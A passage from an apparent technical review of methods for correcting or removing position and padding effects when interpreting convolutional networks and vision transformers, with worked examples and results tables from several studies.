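Bayat Makou and colleagues caution that this isn't evidence of different computations, because they didn't test position-specific circuits on other bands' prompts. They scored connections but didn't repeat the circuit search with separate positions. For the three larger models, the scores also came from different data than the circuits. The two sets of similarities can't show how much of the difference between bands comes from using other connections and how much from using the same ones at other tokens, because some terms cancel in the sums. Every prompt also has the same 22-token layout,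 so the check couldn't show whether the circuit would change if the sequence appeared later in a text.

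## Correcting the analysis or changing the network

Anyone interpreting an existing network has to correct the analysis, because changing the padding or the weights produces a different network, and findings about the new network may not hold for the original. Designers who are still building a network can instead remove the cause of the broken symmetry.

### Subtracting position means

The simplest correction is to average the activations at each position over many inputs and subtract that average. In Song and Zhong's notation, subtracting μ + pos[t] from the activations h[c, t] leaves ctx[c] + resid[c, t]. The correction removes any constant that a border adds, but it doesn't help an analyst who then ranks inputs by their mean activation over positions, because it shifts every input's mean by the same amount, μ.

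In the example below, a border adds 2 to a stripe detector's activations and halves its response to stripes. Stripes cover each cell in 20% of the images. A second detector responds to sky the same way everywhere, but sky covers a top cell in 60% of the images and a bottom cell in 10%.

| Detector and cell | Raw value without and with the content | Position mean | Corrected values |
|---|---|---|---|
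| Stripes, interior | 0 and 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 and 0.8 |
| Stripes, border | 2 and 2.5 | 2.1 | −0.1 and 0.4 |
| Sky, top | 0 and 1 | 0.6 | −0.6 and 0.4 |
| Sky, bottom | 0 and 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 and 0.9 |

The correction removes the constant of 2, but stripes still raise the activation by 1 in the interior and only 0.5 at the border. Subtracting a mean can't remove this interaction between position and content. The correction also makes the equivariant sky detector depend on position, because the same patch of sky now scores 0.4 at the top and 0.9 at the bottom. This happens because photographs usually have sky at the top, so the mean subtracted there is higher. Estimating the means from noise, textures or randomly placed crops reduces this problem.

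The corrected activations are suitable for analysis but not for feeding back into the network, which may need the position information. Song and Zhong found that in more than 43% of GPT-2's attention heads, the position part of the attention scores was highest for the current token at over 80% of positions. When Mannes and colleagues replaced a vision transformer's 20 position features with their average values, accuracy was 62.8%, compared with 80.8% for the position-preserving exchange described earlier.

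### Removing position directions

Position can also interfere with comparisons between images. *INSID3* (Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues, 2026) used DINOv3's features to find the same object in two images, but patches on the left of one image tended to match patches on the left of the other, whatever they showed.

To correct this, they fed the network an image of noise and found the main directions in its features. If the columns of B are these directions, the corrected features of a patch are

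z′ = z − B Bᵀ z.

In a related task, matching points on objects across images, the correction raised the share of correct matches by up to 6.6 percentage points. Cuttano and colleagues kept the original features for grouping patches within an image, where spatial structure helps.

This projection removes everything along the chosen directions, including some interactions and any content that shares those directions. It would probably remove more content from Llama 2 than from GPT-2, because the position and context parts of the activations are more similar in Llama 2. Song and Zhong measured an average cosine similarity between the two parts of 0.05 for GPT-2 and 0.19 for Llama 2 on web text, and 0.32 for Llama 2 on Wikipedia articles.

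The projection may also fail to remove all position information. *Franca* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly finds and removes the directions that best predict a patch's row and column, usually for up to nine rounds. It stops when a linear probe can do no better, so nonlinear position information can remain. Pawlowsky and colleagues tested a separately trained network for cleaning up DINOv2's features. This network lowered the R² of their position probe only from 0.86 to 0.80, and strengthened the vertical pattern while weakening the horizontal one.

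An analyst can use the same projection to check whether a finding depends on position. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) reports that smooth patterns in a DINO model's features still followed the outlines of objects after the projection. This suggests that the patterns come mainly from content, although the projection removes only the linear part of the position information.

### Excluding the border and reporting by position

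An analyst can avoid all padding effects by excluding every cell whose receptive field extends beyond the image, but this works well only in early layers. The table shows how many cells remain after the last convolution in each block of VGG16, at an input size of 224 pixels.

| Block | Full map | Cells the padding can't reach | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224 × 224 | 220 × 220 | 96% |
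| 2 | 112 × 112 | 106 × 106 | 90% |
| 3 | 56 × 56 | 46 × 46 | 67% |
| 4 | 28 × 28 | 16 × 16 | 33% |
| 5 | 14 × 14 | 2 × 2 | 2% |

Excluding every cell that padding can affect leaves none in the last map of ResNet-50. Adding a wide margin of the surrounding photograph, as in the earlier test of border effects, would keep padding from affecting the middle cells, but those cells would no longer show how the network behaves in normal use. Exclusion also fails if normalization spreads border effects across the map, and it doesn't correct errors from strides.

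Averaging over small shifts can reduce stride errors. In the earlier max-pooling example, the mean was 0.5 or 1 depending on a one-cell shift. Averaging over both shifts gives 0.75 wherever the pattern starts.

Scoring the border and interior separately keeps all the data. When Islam and colleagues did this for street scenes, zero padding had a small advantage over reflected padding in the outer 10% of the image and almost none further in. But the zero-padded network scored 1.4 points lower in the outermost ring than overall, and some of that gap must come from objects that the edge cuts off. Comparing two kinds of padding in the same ring is therefore safer than comparing the border with the interior.

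Reporting a result for every position removes nothing, so the reader can see interactions as well as constant effects. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) maps each feature's average activation by patch. The maps show features for particular rows, columns and patches in early layers, and more diffuse patterns in deeper layers. Position-aware circuits similarly give separate results for each token position in a text.

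Averaging each cell separately makes the estimates noisier. On a 7 × 7 map, each cell provides 1/49 of the data, so its average has about seven times the standard error of the overall average if the cells are independent. Grouping the cells into rings of 24, 16, 8 and 1 reduces the noise but can hide differences between left and right.

### Equivariant sparse autoencoders

An SAE may learn several features for the same content if the network represents that content differently after a transformation. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Erdogan and Lucic, 2025) avoids this by learning the content and the transformation separately.

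In one version, the SAE receives the activations for a rotated image and has to reconstruct those for the unrotated one. This pushes it to use the same features for both. Separately, a matrix M learns how a rotation changes the activations:

ψ(g x) ≈ M ψ(x),

where x is the image, g a quarter-turn and ψ(x) the activations. Applying M to the SAE's reconstruction gives the activations for the rotated image, and applying it twice gives those for a half-turn.

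The base network doesn't have to be exactly equivariant, because M is learned from its actual activations. The table shows the R² between the predicted and actual activations for rotated images, with and without M.

| Base network | Images | Assuming no change | With learned M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | Simple shapes | 0.176 | 0.993 |
| Vision transformer | Simple shapes | 0.950 | 0.981 |
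| ConvNeXt | Galaxies | 0.908 | 0.942 |
| DinoBloom, based on DINOv2 | Blood cells | 0.777 | 0.883 |

M describes the small convolutional network almost perfectly but leaves about 12% of the variance unexplained in the blood-cell model. A single matrix can't capture changes that depend nonlinearly on the image.

Erdogan and Lucic judged the SAEs by how well probes performed on their output. In one setting with simple images, probes had to detect a particular shape in a particular place and orientation. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was up to 0.74 with the new SAEs and 0.69 with an ordinary SAE of the same size. The new SAEs did better in nearly every comparison, but in one test with flipped images, probes located shapes better using an ordinary SAE with four times as many features.

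Their reconstructions were generally worse for the vision transformer, the galaxy model and the blood-cell model. Better probes are useful, but they don't prove that the features match the network's own computation, and probes on the original activations often performed even better. The training also forces the SAE's features to be similar for rotated images, so this similarity is not evidence about the network. An analyst should judge the network's symmetry from M and from what M fails to explain.

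The experiments cover rotations and flips, not shifts. Four quarter-turns restore the original image, but an ordinary shift pushes content out of the frame, and no matrix can recover that content. A matrix for the whole last feature map of ResNet-50 would also need about 10 billion entries. A smaller matrix applied to each cell would have to differ between the border and the interior, which the method doesn't currently allow.

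### Full padding and learned padding

A network's designer can choose padding so that every input cell is used equally. Kayhan and van Gemert trained ResNets on 200 ImageNet classes with ordinary zero padding and with full padding, and also added blur filters before downsampling. They measured consistency, which is how often a network predicted the same class for two random diagonal shifts of up to 64 pixels.

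| Network | Ordinary | Full padding | Blur filters | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 86.43% | 88.38% | 88.32% | 90.03% |
| ResNet-34 | 87.62% | 90.12% | 89.21% | 91.53% |
| ResNet-50 | 90.21% | 91.36% | 91.68% | 92.75% |
| ResNet-101 | 90.76% | 91.71% | 92.36% | 92.86% |

The two gains are nearly additive. For ResNet-18, they were 1.95 and 1.89 points separately and 3.60 points together. This is consistent with full padding mainly correcting border effects and blurring mainly correcting downsampling, but full padding also enlarges the feature maps, which could account for some of its benefit.

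Full padding helps most when training data are scarce. With 50 training images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 26.4% to 31.1%. With all the data, ResNet-50 performed similarly with and without full padding. Full padding made training take 15% longer, and anyone interpreting the network still has to check the individual maps for traces of the padded zeros.

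Peripheral Prediction Padding (PP-Pad) trains a small network to predict the padding values on each side of a feature map from the nearest rows or columns. *Improving Translation Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks with Peripheral Prediction Padding* (Mukai and Yamanaka, 2023) tested this on segmentation by cutting overlapping patches from 100 photographs. Most pixels appeared in several patches, so Mukai and Yamanaka could count how often a pixel's predicted label changed from patch to patch.

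| Padding | Overlap with correct labels | Pixels with inconsistent labels |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 33.2% | 64.8% |
| Replicated | 30.6% | 65.5% |
| Circular | 31.1% | 63.4% |
| PP-Pad, using 2 rows | 33.5% | 61.0% |
| PP-Pad, using 3 rows | 34.7% | 64.7% |
| PP-Pad, using 10 rows | 34.9% | 63.2% |

The best version of PP-Pad reduced inconsistency by only 3.8 points, and the version with three rows barely reduced it. The differences between versions are almost as large as the improvement, so this is weak evidence that learned padding makes a network more translation invariant. Many of the remaining inconsistencies may be unrelated to padding, because a patch containing only part of a dog gives the network less information than one containing the whole dog. PP-Pad also tripled training time and made predictions 25% to 32% slower.

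Mukai and Yamanaka trained the network with zero padding for 160 epochs, then switched to each type of padding and trained for another 160. Without this retraining, the filters would receive border values that didn't occur in training. Changing the padding without retraining can still help locate a border effect, as it did in the traffic-light detector, but the resulting accuracy doesn't show how well a network designed with that padding would work.

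### Blur filters and shifted pairs

Unlike blur filters, AugShift, a training method from Islam and colleagues, leaves the architecture unchanged. It gives the network two crops of the same image and minimizes

ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + λ · (mean squared difference between z₁ and z₂),

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the usual classification losses, z₁ and z₂ are the features after global average pooling, and λ sets the weight of the last term. The researchers compared both methods in ResNet-18. Each entry gives accuracy, then consistency under random shifts of up to eight pixels.

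| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.1%, 90.8% | 72.6%, 70.1% | 69.7%, 89.5% |
| Blur filters | 92.5%, 92.5% | 72.4%, 78.2% | 71.4%, 90.5% |
| AugShift | 92.1%, 94.8% | 72.6%, 85.6% | 70.1%, 90.2% |

On CIFAR-100, AugShift improved consistency by 15.5 points and blur filters improved it by 8.1, at almost the same accuracy. On ImageNet, the gains were only about one point. Islam and colleagues suggest that networks learn more invariance from large datasets without special training.

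AugShift processes two crops per image during training but adds no computation afterward, whereas blur filters add a little to every prediction. More important for interpretation, AugShift compares only the pooled features, so the maps before pooling can still respond differently to the same content at different positions, as long as their averages agree. Blurring acts on the maps themselves. A builder who wants channels that mean the same thing at every position should therefore measure the equivariance error of individual layers after either change.

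### Replacing the head or the position signal

If a flattened head is part of the problem, global average pooling can replace it. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues made this change in VGG16 and reduced its trainable weights from 5.2 million to 82,000. They also used convolutional features with global average pooling to measure how similar two images look to people. On a dataset not used for training, the rank correlation with human judgments rose from 0.75 to 0.89.

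Vision transformers need a different repair. Pawlowsky and colleagues first tried to adapt DINOv2's learned position signal without further training, such as by tiling or zooming it. This either degraded the features or left effects at the edges. They then replaced the signal with ALiBi, which reduces attention between patches more the farther apart they are, and trained the new network to reproduce the original's features. They measured distances as if opposite edges of the image were joined, so no patch had a special position.

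The R² of the position probe on microscope images fell from 0.86 to −0.06, and the new features performed about as well as the originals in standard segmentation tests. A control network with an absolute position signal relearned the old pattern from the same training targets, so the choice of position signal matters. The disadvantages are higher memory use (765 MB instead of 240 MB for a 1,500 × 1,500 pixel image) and less coherent features for large objects.

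### When position should stay

Kayhan and van Gemert designed full padding to remove position information, but they say a network should use location when it truly distinguishes the classes. Location often does in segmentation, as it did with the noisy X-rays described earlier.

The ranking of the paddings changes for textures, which have no typical layout. In one of the texture tests by Islam and colleagues, ResNet-50 reached 85.0% accuracy with reflected padding, 81.7% with zeros and 76.3% without padding. They attribute reflection's advantage over zeros to weaker position information, but reflection also continues the texture beyond the edge, which could help by itself.

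Padding can improve accuracy for reasons other than the position information it provides. In another experiment, Islam and colleagues placed small photographs on a white canvas divided into 13 × 13 cells. A ResNet-18 recognized the objects with 79.7% accuracy with zero padding and 24.9% without. They attribute the drop to lost position information, but recognizing an object doesn't require knowing where it is. Their unpadded network also stretches its feature maps to make them fit together, which misaligns them slightly and may have contributed to the drop.

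In vision transformers, position can be essential for telling patches apart. *Geometry without Position?* (2026) reports that features from different places became nearly interchangeable when researchers removed the position signal from trained models. Pawlowsky and colleagues say position is useful for layered materials and images with spatial gradients, and suggest adding coordinates to the cleaned features when needed.

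Builders can also keep positional information but separate it from content. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) does this in text models and reports better probe results for 42 of 65 linguistic phenomena. This separation should also help with interpretation, because researchers could examine or remove positional information without first finding the directions that encode it.

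### From test result to action

| Test result | For an existing network | For a network still in development |
|---|---|---|
| A probe finds position, but moving objects doesn't change the output | Correct comparisons between positions. Leave the network's activations alone. | No change needed for the output. |
| The border adds the same pattern to every image | Subtract position means estimated from images without a typical layout. | Try other padding and train with it. |
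| The same content gets a different response near the border | Report results by distance from the border. In early layers, exclude the affected cells. | Compare full, reflected and learned padding. |
| Errors disappear at shifts that are multiples of the stride | Average results over several small shifts. | Add blur filters before downsampling. |
| Moving an object changes the output, and location is relevant to the task | Report results by position. | Keep position, preferably as a separate input. |
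| Moving an object changes the output, and location is irrelevant to the task | Report where the network fails. | Train on shifted pairs or remove the source of position, then repeat the shift test. |
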